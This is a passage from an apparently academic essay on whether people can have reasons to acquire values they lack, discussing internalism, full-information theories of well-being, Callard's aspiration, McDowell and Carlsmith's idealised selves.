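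Queloz argues that internalism, though it may sound self-absorbed, doesn't require people to inspect their own motives before deciding whether to help someone. A person's concern for others may be what makes a stranger's need a reason for her, even though she is thinking only about the stranger, just as she needs her eyes to see but doesn't see them.

### Rosati's person without empathy

Williams's condition is about reasons for action, but Connie Rosati applied a similar one to a person's good, and used it in 1995 against theories that appeal to a fully informed self. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains Rosati's argument with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, her idealised self has to empathise with them, and may then want her to be kinder.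 But if the actual woman has no empathy, the wishes of an empathetic version of herself may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would want her to order chocolate pie.

This case is a harder problem for the informed-self view than most examples of changed standards. When someone reads of a death in a letter and loses her taste for company, the change follows the information. Rosati's advisor has to change first, because only someone with empathy can learn part of what she needs to know. So a theorist can't avoid the problem by stopping the process as soon as the advisor has all the facts.

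Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the advisor must know everything about the person's options. If the advisor had to know only what the actual person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. That would bring the advisor closer to the person she advises, but it would also limit her advice. Someone incapable of empathy could not know from the inside what her friends feel, so an advisor with the same limits could not base advice on it.

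Rosati was not sure how much her argument showed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that she did not require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She allowed that people could give it authority so long as it addressed the concerns that led them to consult it. She also worried that becoming informed would change someone so much that it might give her repugnant traits. (Her other main argument, that no single advisor could fully appreciate very different lives, concerns whether the informed self is possible at all.)

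In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the informed self in two ways. Rosati had objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, so it cannot help her decide what kind of person to be if her ideals conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that her ideals are part of her motivational system. He seems to be right, and his point helps the listener if she already wishes she were a musical person. He also argues that the changes involved in becoming informed are beneficial, but Rosati's unempathetic person could ask by whose standards. If the changes serve what she already cares about, her present standards justify them. Otherwise, Beaulieu has assumed that the informed self has the authority she questions.

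In 1996 Rosati proposed a test that something must pass to be good for a person. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes it as having two tiers. The first requires that the person, under the best possible conditions for judging such things, would want it for her actual self if she were about to step into her actual self's position. The second requires that the actual person cares what she would want under those conditions, and that she does so in an ordinary state of mind, not asleep, drunk, deluded, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. She doesn't have to be drawn to the thing itself, so quartets could pass the second tier even if they still bored the listener.

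The agent's answer at the second tier may depend on how much she knows about her ideal self. Most people would say they care what they would want if they were better informed, but they might stop caring if they learned that their informed selves had first changed in character. Rosati's own example of the person without empathy suggests this. The test doesn't settle which of the two attitudes should count.

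Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, examines five arguments that Rosati gives for internalism about a person's good and concludes that all of them fail. He also argues that the two-tier test is wrong because it is inconsistent with every substantive theory of well-being. The test could conflict with hedonism if someone valued austerity for its own sake and would go on doing so however much she learned. Her ideal self would then not want her to have the pleasures that hedonists say are good for her. The second tier has odd results whatever theory one holds. If a sober, cheerful woman has no interest in what any hypothetical version of herself would want, the test implies that nothing is good for her, including the warm bath she is enjoying.

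Rosati's argument against the informed self is stronger than the test she proposed in its place. It shows that a person may have no concern that her informed self's advice addresses, but it doesn't follow that her good depends on what she thinks of idealised selves in general.

### Shemmer's limits on what an advisor may want

Shemmer argues, without assuming internalism, that Railton's own theory, on which a person's good is what his fully informed self would want him to want, leads to a limit much like Williams's. He starts from the fact that an advisor's wishes for someone else may have nothing to do with that person's good. For example, a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often is thinking of his own convenience. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self would probably just be perverse.

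The informed self therefore has to adjust what he wants for himself to suit someone in a different position, and Railton gives no rule for doing so. One might tell the informed self to leave out whatever the actual man wouldn't enjoy, or to be benevolent. Shemmer objects that either instruction would make the theory circular, because they rely on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the theory is meant to explain.

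He imposes three constraints instead. The advice must be reasonable, meaning the informed self must have good reason to want the actual man to have the desire. It must respect a minimal kind of autonomy, so that someone the man reasonably trusts could at least in principle see why the man should accept it. And the procedure must give a determinate answer, because Railton defines a person's good as whatever the procedure produces.

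Shemmer then considers four ways to read Railton, using a milder version of Williams's petrol case. A man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes.

On the first reading, the informed self wants the man to stop wanting the drink while his beliefs stay the same. But the man still believes that it is gin, so his desire would have to vanish for no reason he could see. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to want such a break in someone's psychology unless the alternative was disastrous. One might reply that nobody has to carry out the informed self's wishes, which only indicate what is good for the man. Shemmer answers that Railton has no independent account of the man's good. The theory relies only on the process by which the informed self forms his wishes, so that process has to make sense.

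On the second reading, the informed self imagines that the man already knows everything the informed self knows. This makes clear how the man's desires would change, but it also turns him into his informed self. Railton moved to the advice model because what suits an informed person may not suit an uninformed one.

On the third reading, the informed self imagines only that the man has learned what the informed self wishes. If the man trusts his informed self, he could sensibly change his mind about the drink. But this still doesn't determine what the informed self should wish for.

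Shemmer's fourth reading adds the missing rule. The informed self may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for the man to adopt it on learning of the wish. Whether that would be rational depends on whether the informed self could justify it to him or to someone he could trust. The lemonade case is then straightforward, because somebody can test the liquid and the man already wants to avoid bitter drinks.

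A case of conversion motivates this rule. Suppose that a man's informed self becomes religious, and that his information permits the conversion without requiring it. The informed self now wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert merely because he had heard of this wish, and that the informed self therefore can't justifiably want him to convert.

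According to Shemmer, three limits follow. The first is that the advice must concern means to aims the man already has or ought to have. Suppose he has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and his informed self tries vanilla and prefers it. Tasting the vanilla caused this preference but did not justify it, so the informed self has no justification to offer him. The informed self could, however, justify advice against a certain way of studying if he knew it would make the man fail an exam he wanted to pass.

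One objection is that the man would prefer vanilla too if he tried it. Shemmer replies that this might mean that vanilla would satisfy the man's standing desire for pleasure, but then the theory again relies on the notion of pleasure it was supposed to explain. Or it might mean that the man's hypothetical preference makes vanilla good for him. But on a desire theory, a preference makes something good for the person who has it, and the man does not yet have this one.

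Shemmer's second limit concerns experiences that nobody else can check. In the example, a gay man's informed self has his first relationship with a woman and comes to find gay relationships disgusting. The informed self reports that he now feels a delight that the actual man has felt before and wants to feel again, and a disgust that the actual man wants to avoid. If true, this report would connect the advice with the actual man's existing aims. But neither he nor anyone he trusts could verify it, and Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for him to change his life because of it.

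The third limit is that the informed self's own preferences may change. Even someone who knew everything else would learn what it is like to live through one more moment. If the informed self's wishes for the actual man changed along with his preferences for himself, the theory would not settle what is good for the man. Shemmer concludes that these wishes must rest on something stable: the man's own aims and public information about how to achieve them.

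Shemmer's case against vanilla is hard to accept. A man can have ordinary evidence about what he will like, such as the opinions of friends who share his tastes, and can want a nice dessert without a theory of pleasure. Demanding verification also seems too strict for desserts, although it is sensible to demand more before giving up a relationship. But the first limit is much more plausible when the informed self has acquired a new standard and not just tried a new flavour. The listener's trained self can tell her a great deal about counterpoint, but unless some of it bears on what she already cares about, that self is in the same position as the religious convert.

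Shemmer readily admits that his limits conflict with common judgements about well-being. A man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler. If he had been in the mood for a drama and gone to one, he would have had a great time. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him. His informed self has seen the Bond film and hated it, but he can't point to any fact that would have justified a change of plan to someone who wanted a good action film.

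The other, more disturbing case is a bigot who hates gay people, intellectuals and anyone he thinks too sensitive. Shemmer stipulates that this hatred is not just a matter of his beliefs. The bigot's informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man, loses the prejudice and wants to move to San Francisco. This informed self thinks the bigot's upbringing is keeping him from happiness, and Shemmer expects readers to agree. But the bigot could only conclude that his informed self was bewitched, or that the isolation had affected his mind. No one the bigot trusts could show him otherwise. On the fourth reading, then, his informed self can't reasonably want him to change, and gives him no reason to.

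The same rule protects the gay man from his homophobic informed self. A theorist who wants to keep that protection and also give the bigot a reason needs a way to tell good changes of standards from bad ones, and Shemmer's constraints don't provide one. The problem may be less common in practice, because prejudice usually depends partly on false beliefs about its targets, and public information can correct these. Shemmer leaves readers to choose between giving up the analysis and revising their intuitions. Those who revise their intuitions accept that a person's good depends on his current desires and on those he has good reason to acquire, given his stable aims and information that is in principle public.

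### Counting only actual desires

If the informed self is either too alien to trust or unable to recommend anything new, a subjectivist might stop consulting it. Mark Murphy recommended this in 1999, arguing that the case for appealing to better-informed desires is too weak, especially since theories that appeal to them face such serious criticisms.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, develops a theory of this kind. It counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Satisfying one is good for a person in proportion to the desire's intensity, and frustrating one is bad in the same proportion. The desire must still exist when the person gets its object. The value of a life is the sum:

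value of a life = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

Heathwood's example is a thirsty man who doesn't know that the river beside him is polluted. He is in the same position as the man with the cherry allergy. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and the resulting illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 40. Drinking gives 5 − 40, or −35, and staying thirsty gives −5, so drinking is worse for him overall. The drink is still good for him in itself. If he were to die a few minutes later either way, before he fell ill, the life in which he drank would be better.

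Heathwood also holds that an objectionable origin doesn't on its own make a desire defective. Someone might watch late-night infomercials and come to want a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. If they have lost interest by the time it arrives, getting it doesn't benefit them, because they no longer have the desire. If they are delighted with it and can afford it, Heathwood says they are better off.

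On this theory of actual desires, the listener's good can extend beyond her present standards. After ten years of lessons, her desire to hear quartets would be an actual desire, and satisfying it would add to the value of her life. Suppose the lessons frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20 and the concerts later satisfy desires with a total of 60, while staying at home would have brought her 30. The musical life is then better by 40 to 30, provided that intensities before and after training are comparable. A theory that bases her *reasons* on what she wants now would imply that she has no reason to take the lessons if none of her present desires favoured them.

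The sum also seems to rise when people acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug that neither pleases nor hurts him. The person would wake every morning with an intense desire for another injection and would always have one available, so he would satisfy many intense desires. Parfit thought it implausible that this would benefit the person.

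In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In one sense, a person wants something if he is disposed to try to get it. In the other, he wants it if it attracts him. Heathwood counts only the second kind of desire as relevant to well-being. An addict may reach for the syringe without being attracted to it, and Heathwood says the same about Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees.

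Heathwood uses the distinction even where full information would be the more familiar solution. A man spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes for the sake of his health and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment he did what he most wanted, yet he would have been better off smoking. An idealiser could say that the man wouldn't have wanted to abstain if he had known how soon he would die. Heathwood thinks ideal desire theories are untenable, although he doesn't argue for this there. He suggests instead that the man's desire to abstain doesn't count because abstaining never attracted him.

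Requiring genuine attraction doesn't exclude the refrigerator's hum, though. Someone who adores the hum is as attracted to it as any trained listener is to a quartet, and can satisfy the desire all day. Heathwood's treatment of the haircutting machine suggests that he should say the drug benefits her. That answer is consistent, and perhaps less absurd than it sounds if she really is happy. But the theory needs no account of which acquired standards have authority only because it counts all of them.

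### Replies to the internalist

Critics of internalism often begin with an example that Williams used. A husband treats his wife badly, and nothing he cares about could lead him, by sound deliberation, to treat her better. Williams accepted that the husband has no reason to be nicer to her. He also thought that other people could truthfully call the husband cruel or selfish and say that things would be better if he changed. Williams dismissed as bluff only the further suggestion that the husband must be irrational.

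Many people find this view hard to accept, so internalists need a good argument for it. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, thinks that Williams's own argument is somewhat unclear and that few who claim to understand it find it convincing. He considers several newer arguments and rejects them all.

Alan Goldman argues that an action succeeds when it satisfies the desire that prompted it, and that reasons for action show how to succeed. Brunero replies with the example of a time he kicked his garage door in frustration. The kick satisfied his desire to kick the door, so by Goldman's measure it was as successful as walking away would have been if he had wanted to walk away. But he had more reason to walk away. Goldman can say that the kick frustrated a deeper desire to avoid pain. That redefines success as satisfying one's desires as far as possible, and Brunero doubts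 that every action has that aim.

Julia Markovits compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. She holds that, apart from what the senses provide, what people have reason to believe depends on what they already believe and on the rules of coherent reasoning. Reasons for action should likewise depend on what people already want. Brunero offers the counterexample of a doctor who negligently fails to check a patient's chart. He holds that the doctor had conclusive reason to believe the drug would harm this patient, even if nothing she already believed supported that conclusion.

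Brunero adds that the comparison would fail even if Markovits were right about belief. A central motive for tying a doctor's reasons to her beliefs or evidence is that she isn't to blame for prescribing a drug if she could not have discovered that the patient was allergic to it. But if she knows about the allergy and prescribes the drug anyway, the fact that none of her desires favours protecting the patient doesn't excuse her.

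This is a good reply to Markovits. It is weaker against Williams, who could blame the doctor for her cruelty without saying that she had a reason to act differently. It also has little bearing on the listener, since nobody would blame her for staying at home. To show that the listener may have a reason to change, a critic needs an example in which someone's own good is at stake.

Hawkins gives the example of Martha, a gifted artist who suffers from regular bouts of serious depression. A medication would end the depressions and make healthy relationships possible, but it would also slightly alter her personality and make her art much worse. Hawkins asks readers to suppose that the medicated life would be the best one open to her. Martha might know exactly what that life would contain and what it would be like, and still have no wish to live it, even when she is well. Hawkins thinks that she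 nevertheless has most reason to take the medicine now.

Hawkins accepts a kind of internalism about goods that a person already has. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, isn't happy doing it and sees no value in it. Writing can't be good for Samia in itself while she responds to it like that. But Hawkins argues that a merely possible good doesn't have to appeal to a person in advance, because the best way forward sometimes requires her to change first. On this view, an evening of quartets would do the untrained listener no good tonight, but she might still have a reason to start lessons, even if nothing could persuade her of it.

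The example assumes that the medicated life is better for Martha, which she might dispute if she cares more about her art than about being well. Hawkins's pluralist assumptions allow her to stipulate that the relationships and other achievements outweigh the lost art. A subjectivist will ask whether Martha's present standards or her later ones determine the weights of these goods. Hawkins's argument is therefore more effective against someone who already agrees that one of the two lives is better for Martha and denies only that this gives her a reason.

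Sarch thinks that many subjectivists are in that position without realising it. People often reject objective theories of welfare because they tacitly accept internalism about reasons. Sarch argues that subjective theories, including those based on pleasure or satisfied desires, are also incompatible with internalism, and concludes that we should reject internalism. Heathwood's sum shows how the conflict can arise. Desires that the listener would acquire later can make the musical life better for her, even if no reasoning from her present motives would lead her to care about them. Anyone who accepts the sum and agrees with Heathwood that welfare provides reasons must say that she has a reason that Williams would deny she has.

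Williams could avoid the conflict by denying that a person's welfare always gives her reasons, much as he denied that her needs always do. That denial is hard to accept in cases of severe depression. Hawkins describes a woman who can't respond to her family's love or see any point in treatment, although treatment would give her a life she would enjoy. If no sound deliberation could lead her to want it, an internalist has to say that she has no reason to accept her family's help, even though they may have every reason to help her recover.

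## The view that there can be reasons to acquire standards one lacks

Many people who love string quartets once found them dull and worked at listening until they enjoyed them. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how such work can be both rational and the person's own doing. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson, who denies that people are morally responsible for what they do. If a person's new values follow from values she already had, she has only worked out what she was already committed to and hasn't really changed. If the new values don't follow from the old ones, they came to her by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring about the change herself.

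Suppose the woman who is indifferent to quartets values her friends' company and discovers that she can keep their company only by learning to like their music. Her new interest is a means to something she already valued. Now suppose that she hates quartets. Coming to like them would be a real change, but the discovery about her friends can't explain it, because she could drop her friends instead. If she keeps her friends because she cares about them more than she hates the music, she is still acting on her old values. If neither matters more to her, which way she goes is a matter of luck.

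An earlier decision about what kind of person to be doesn't solve the problem. Someone who wants to be healthier may join a gym, expecting to come to like exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation and doesn't object to it, but it starts from a concern for health that the person already has. If we ask where that concern came from, the same dilemma arises, and if we keep tracing values back to earlier choices, we eventually reach a small child who can't choose values at all.

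### Aspiration

Callard finds two requirements in the dilemma. Continuity requires the values of the earlier and later selves to depend on each other rationally. Novelty requires the later self to have some value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the later self's values have to depend on the earlier self's. Callard reverses the dependence, so that the earlier self's values depend on the later self's. The learner looks up to the person she is trying to become and measures her own efforts against that person as well as she can.

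The learner's half-formed interest makes her practise, and the practice produces her later love of music, so the view doesn't require the future to cause the past. But whether an hour of listening went well depends on how it compares with the listening of someone who has already learned.

Callard calls this kind of self-change aspiration, and it is mostly slow work. People take classes, copy mentors and repeat exercises until they get them right, without knowing in advance what counts as right. They also need a different kind of help from a patient, who can leave medical knowledge to her doctor because she already knows that she wants to be cured. A music student has to learn to appreciate music herself, relying on her teacher less and less. Single decisions matter less than they seem to. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that people who decide to become parents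 have usually spent a long time imagining it and watching other people's children.

A learner can begin because she has an inkling of the value. She doesn't yet know what is good about quartets, but she has heard enough to suspect that she is missing something. This inkling doesn't logically entail her later love of quartets, but the two are connected. Callard accepts that the inkling may come from luck. A man who happens to be in Osaka might become curious about the exceptional food there, but luck doesn't explain the years he then spends training his palate. This seems an adequate answer to Strawson's dilemma, unless making oneself requires starting from nothing.

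### The two faces of a proleptic reason

In Callard's main example, a student takes a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains the example by comparing two students, Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, and may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, but she would refuse a shortcut that taught her nothing about music.

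The grade can't be Jane's whole reason, since she would turn down an easy way to get it. If she said that she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be pretending to love music already. We can't add the two reasons together either, because that would describe a music lover, and it would be odd for a music lover to take a beginners' class. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single "proleptic" reason with two faces. The proximate face, which includes grades and chocolate, appeals to the person she is now. The distal face is the value of music as she will appreciate it later, which she can only partly see now.

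Williams's internalism allows only reasons that a person could reach by sound deliberation from her present motives, and Callard argues that proleptic reasons are not of this kind. She discusses Williams's own example of deliberation, working out what would make for an entertaining evening. Someone who wants such an evening may not know what form it will take, but she fully knows why she is finishing her work in the afternoon. Jane, by contrast, buys a bus pass to get to her class, and if pressed she would have to admit that she doesn't fully know why, because she doesn't fully know why she is taking the class. To reach the distal face of her reason by deliberation, she would have to imagine the value that she is taking the class to discover.

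Callard told Richard Marshall in an interview that internalists make the same mistake as someone who thinks an arrow's flight is just a series of positions. They list what a person wants at each moment and leave out that she is on her way somewhere. On Callard's view, Jane's wish to acquire a desire is not one more desire on the list.

Railton treats the idealised self as an adviser, but on this view it serves as a target. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, can take his fully informed self's word for it and drink clear fluids without knowing why. If Jane's trained self told her that quartets are wonderful, she might practise harder, but she would be no better at hearing what is wonderful about them. When Jane notices that she has followed the first violin and missed the cello, she is comparing herself with someone who would have heard both. She can't yet say how much an evening of quartets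 is worth by the acquired standards *t*, but she gradually learns what those standards are as she moves towards them.

On this view, someone with no inkling of a thing's value has no proleptic reason to pursue it. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, quotes Callard as saying that nobody would have any reason to seek contact with something for which she had no preference or appreciation. So a listener who is indifferent to quartets has no proleptic reason to take lessons until something in the music catches her attention. This requirement helps answer a question that Railton's theory left open, about which of her possible tastes she should develop. If she has glimpsed something in music but nothing in golf, she has a proleptic reason to pursue only the music. But the requirement doesn't fully settle the question for most people, because they have inklings of more things than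 they have time to pursue.

### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Wolfson thinks Jane's situation is much less mysterious than Callard makes it seem. If Jane already partly grasps the value of music, that grasp can move her now. She could say that music interests her, that she has been curious ever since she heard a certain piece, or that other people seem to get far more out of music than she does. These are the reasons of someone who wants to learn, not defective versions of the reasons she will have once she has learned.

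Wolfson suspects that the puzzle arises because Callard credits the learner with a partial grasp and then describes someone who has none. Callard's student pinches herself to stay awake, worries about what her teacher thinks, and seems to get no pleasure from the music. If she has no interest in it, Wolfson says, she is probably taking the class out of guilt at not appreciating something she believes to be good, which is also an ordinary motive, though a less attractive one.

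One of Callard's own examples seems to favour Wolfson. Anne and Sue enjoy music equally, but only Anne aspires to appreciate it more. Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take the class, though their desires for music are the same. Wolfson answers that Anne is dissatisfied and Sue isn't, and that dissatisfaction is plainly a present motive. Callard replies in the interview that such dissatisfaction is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire. But Williams never limited the motivational set to desires, so it surely has room for Anne's dissatisfaction.

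Katsafanas makes a similar case from his own experience. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He deliberately set out to enjoy the running itself. As it became easier, he had less reason to stop. He also discovered satisfactions he hadn't known about, such as keeping going when he was tired. He had sufficient reason to run at every point, though the reasons changed.

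He also denies that a reason is of a special kind just because it has two parts that can't simply be added. A good tennis player may want both a hard match and a win. Playing children would give him the win, and tying his shoelaces together would make the match hard, but neither would satisfy him. Nobody needs a new theory of reasons to explain why he looks for a strong opponent he can beat. People also rarely understand their goals completely. Someone quarrelling with a friend knows they are arguing about who was at fault, but may not know how much an old jealousy has to do with it.

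The critics explain persuasively why Jane signs up and does her homework, but it is less clear that her present motives can justify the whole project. Suppose that, by her present standards *s*, satisfying her curiosity has a value of 4, while the lost evenings and sore fingers from ten years of lessons have a disvalue of 50. Her curiosity then gives her some reason to train, but nowhere near enough. Katsafanas's example of running suggests that she doesn't have to decide about all ten years at once. One term has a disvalue of perhaps 2, and by the end of it she may be interested enough to want another. She could reach *t* this way without ever acting on a reason that her motives at the time didn't support.

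The answer fails if Jane loses interest along the way. Suppose that in her third year she is bored, can no longer remember what attracted her to music, and is a month away from hearing how it all fits together. Wolfson says that such a student might reasonably conclude that music isn't for her, or might try to recover the frame of mind in which she began. If she can't recover it and no other present motive supports the lessons, the internalist has to say that she has no reason to continue, whereas Callard can say that she has one, which somebody else may be able to see. In a passage from her book quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, Callard says that people with the right expertise who also know the learner can judge whether she should try harder or give up. Experienced teachers do seem to make this judgement, and it seems to be about more than the student's current wishes.

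### Aspirants and recruits

Trusting other people's judgement about what one will come to value can also go badly wrong. Suppose a student accepts a classmate's invitation to dinner with a religious group because she is lonely. She returns for a weekend because she liked the people, then takes their course because they seem to have a peace of mind she lacks. A year later she gives up her degree and her old friends, and by then she wants to. Each step made sense by the standards she had when she took it. She was curious, admired her teachers and wished to be a different kind of person, which are the ordinary reasons that Wolfson and Katsafanas offer on Jane's behalf.

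An internalist can explain much of what is wrong in real cases of this kind. Cults often lie about what they believe and what they will demand, and on Williams's account a desire that depends on a false belief gives no reason. But a group might hide nothing and still change a person step by step into someone her earlier self would have pitied. If every step had enough support from her motives at the time, the internalist can't say that she went against her reasons.

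Callard's account offers several ways to tell a cult recruit from an aspirant. Aspirants rely on their mentors less as time goes on, while a cult usually wants its members to stay dependent. This sign is useful but not decisive, because a recruit may eventually stop needing a teacher and become one. Callard also says that aspirants reach for a value instead of passively absorbing it. So a young woman who travels around Europe to "find herself" isn't an aspirant unless she is looking for something more specific. But a recruit may also be working hard for something specific, such as enlightenment. And if people with expertise and familiarity are to judge whether the recruit should continue, the group's senior members will claim to be those people.

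Callard's most important answer is that nobody can become bad by aspiring. She told Marshall that aspiration is a way of learning about value, and that "you cannot learn what is not the case". If the group's way of life has no value, the recruit has learned nothing about value from it, however similar her experience is to Jane's. The same answer would apply to someone who trained for years to love the hum of a refrigerator.

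Callard's answer works only if some things are worth valuing and others aren't, whatever people come to feel about them. Wolfson notices this in Callard's claim that nobody can aspire to be a gangster. Callard could have used "value" to mean whatever a person cares about and organises her life around, but a gangster's code of silence is a value in that sense. She has to mean things that really are valuable, so a subjectivist can't use her answer.

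It is also a problem for Callard's claim that the later self is the source of the learner's reasons. If only later selves who value what is worth valuing have this authority, then the authority seems to come from the value. Callard considers the suggestion that the value of music guides the learner directly, and argues that it makes little difference. Pinching oneself at a concert is normally a sign of *not* appreciating the music. It counts as a response to the value of music only because the learner does it to listen properly one day, so any explanation of her behaviour has to mention the listener she will become.

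That seems right about what makes the pinching intelligible. But the later self seems to explain only what the learner is trying to do, not why it is worth doing. Suppose that Jane develops a hearing disorder and has to stop, so that the trained Jane never exists. Jane may still have had an excellent reason to start, and it is easier to say that this reason came from the music than from a person who never existed.

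### McDowell on conversion

John McDowell defends external reasons without deriving them from the preferences of a later self. Williams had argued that a person unmoved by such a reason could come to see it correctly only by deliberating soundly from motives he already had. In *Might there be external reasons?*, first published in 1995, McDowell (2012) accepts that the person must come to see the matter correctly but denies that he must do so by deliberating. Most people learn to care about others' feelings through their upbringing, not through argument. An adult whose upbringing failed to teach him this might learn it through something more like a conversion.

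On this view, a change of standards counts as an improvement if the person ends up seeing correctly what there is reason to do, even if he doesn't reach the new standards by reasoning. The view also meets Williams's demand that a reason be something a person could act on. He could act on the reason if he came to see it, and it would then explain what he did.

McDowell is mainly concerned with ethics, where he thinks it obvious that people can be unmoved by considerations that apply to them. His argument also applies to the listener. If there is something in quartets worth hearing, it was there before her training, and perhaps she already had a reason to learn to hear it.

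McDowell's argument shows that external reasons are possible, but it doesn't identify any. Owen Wingrave's family could use it to tell Owen that a conversion would let him see the glory of a soldier's life. Whether they were right would depend on whether there is any such glory. Williams could therefore say that the argument adds little, since people who already think Owen should enlist will describe his change of heart as coming to see the truth, and people who don't will call it brainwashing. This objection is fair if the argument is meant to persuade Owen, but it is weaker against the claim that one of the two descriptions is correct.

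The objectivist can also distinguish two of Shemmer's cases that Shemmer's own theory treated alike. In one, a bigot loses his hatred after two weeks on an island. In the other, a gay man's informed self finds gay relationships disgusting. Neither man could justify the change to himself beforehand. The objectivist can say that the bigot still has a reason to change, because he would come to see something true about the people he hates, while the gay man has no such reason, because he would not come to see any truth by becoming disgusted.

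### Idealised preferences as testimony

If quartets are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, a trained listener's preference for them can be evidence of their value but doesn't create it. How strong that evidence is depends on how she formed her opinion.

Suppose the untrained listener thinks it as likely as not that quartets have a depth worth years of study. She believes that 80 per cent of those who train would come to love quartets if they had this depth, and that 20 per cent would if they didn't, because people get attached to things they have worked at. She then meets someone, picked at random from those who trained, who loves quartets. The odds that quartets have the depth rise from 1:1 to 80:20, so she should now be 80 per cent confident that they do. But if 99 per cent of those who take the refrigerator drug would adore the hum whether or not it was worth adoring, their delight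 doesn't change the odds that it is.

Unlike Mill's test, this explains why the trained listener's opinion might count and the drugged listener's doesn't. But setting the percentages requires some idea of how training would affect people if there were nothing to appreciate. Trained listeners become more critical as well as more enthusiastic, and will walk out of a bad performance, whereas the drug would presumably make any refrigerator delightful. This is some evidence that the trained listeners are responding to something worth appreciating. Evidence about whether people acquired their standards through deceit or pressure would also affect the percentages.

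If idealised preferences are treated as testimony, it is hard to maintain that a person's own idealised self has special authority over her. A stranger who has trained for ten years is as good a witness to whether quartets are worth loving as a listener's own trained self would be, and the stranger actually exists. Her trained self would know better whether *she* would take to them, but that depends on her abilities and temperament, which a good teacher might be able to judge after a few lessons.

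The value of quartets also doesn't settle whether she in particular should study them. Sanskrit poetry, cricket and mathematics may be worth years of study too, and nobody can pursue everything worth pursuing. An objectivist who says she has a reason to pursue each of them still has to explain why she should take up one rather than another. Callard's idea of an inkling helps here. The music has already begun to interest her, and that may be a good reason for her to choose it, even if her interest isn't what makes the music valuable.

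Defenders of the combined view have to show that the standards she would acquire respond to something valuable independently of those standards, and that training makes people better at noticing it, not just fonder of it. On Callard's version, the later love must also be a fuller grasp of what the learner had an inkling of, not a replacement for it. Internalists who rely on curiosity and admiration don't have to show any of this, since they ask only whether her present motives support the next step, but for the same reason they find it hard to say what went wrong for the recruit.

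A subjectivist might try to keep Callard's last condition and drop the independent value. Callard told Marshall that a new desire can be the "fullest expression" of an old one. Her example is Alcibiades, the young Athenian in Plato's dialogues who wants to rule the world. Socrates tries to show him that he really wants wisdom. If Socrates were right, the wiser Alcibiades would have a claim on the younger one that the drugged listener doesn't have on anybody. But unless wisdom really is the better thing to want, it is hard to see what in the younger man's ambition points to wisdom rather than to a larger empire, which he would probably have chosen himself.

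## The view that the agent must choose which idealised self to trust

One well-informed version of Alcibiades might prefer wisdom, and another the larger empire. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that only a person's own choice can decide which version speaks for him. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) begins with a view he had found attractive, that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable relative to that person. He questions how anyone could pick the process of idealisation.

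### A machine with a stored goal

Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote the goal of maximising paperclips into a slot. Clippy can learn more physics and become far more intelligent while the contents of the slot stay the same. Anyone can check whether an upgrade has preserved Clippy's values by reading the slot. The man who mistook petrol for gin is in a similar position.

But subjectivists have no need to idealise Clippy, since they can already read what is valuable relative to Clippy from its slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. They have a tangle of beliefs, urges, loyalties and habits of thought, which the idealising procedure has to turn into a coherent set of values. A theorist can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view those values are whatever the procedure yields.

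Some of Carlsmith's examples require more of idealisation than others. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens, and he only needs to learn what it is. Betty is passionate about a cause but would reject her passion if she knew that it came from a desire to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two. For Betty, Harriet and Giovanni, something has to determine which of their attitudes should give way. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they first think of mistakes like Alfred's.

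The contrast between Clippy and human beings may be too sharp. Most people's love for their children would survive almost any amount of new information, and the woman who is indifferent to quartets knows how she wants to spend this evening. But Carlsmith needs only the weaker claim, which seems true, that a person's present dispositions don't determine what she would value after very large changes.

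### Deferring to a self one can't understand

Becoming fully informed would change an agent greatly, because no human brain could hold all the relevant facts. Carlsmith therefore pictures his informed self as a being with a galaxy-sized brain, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is "no". Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be an enormous mistake.

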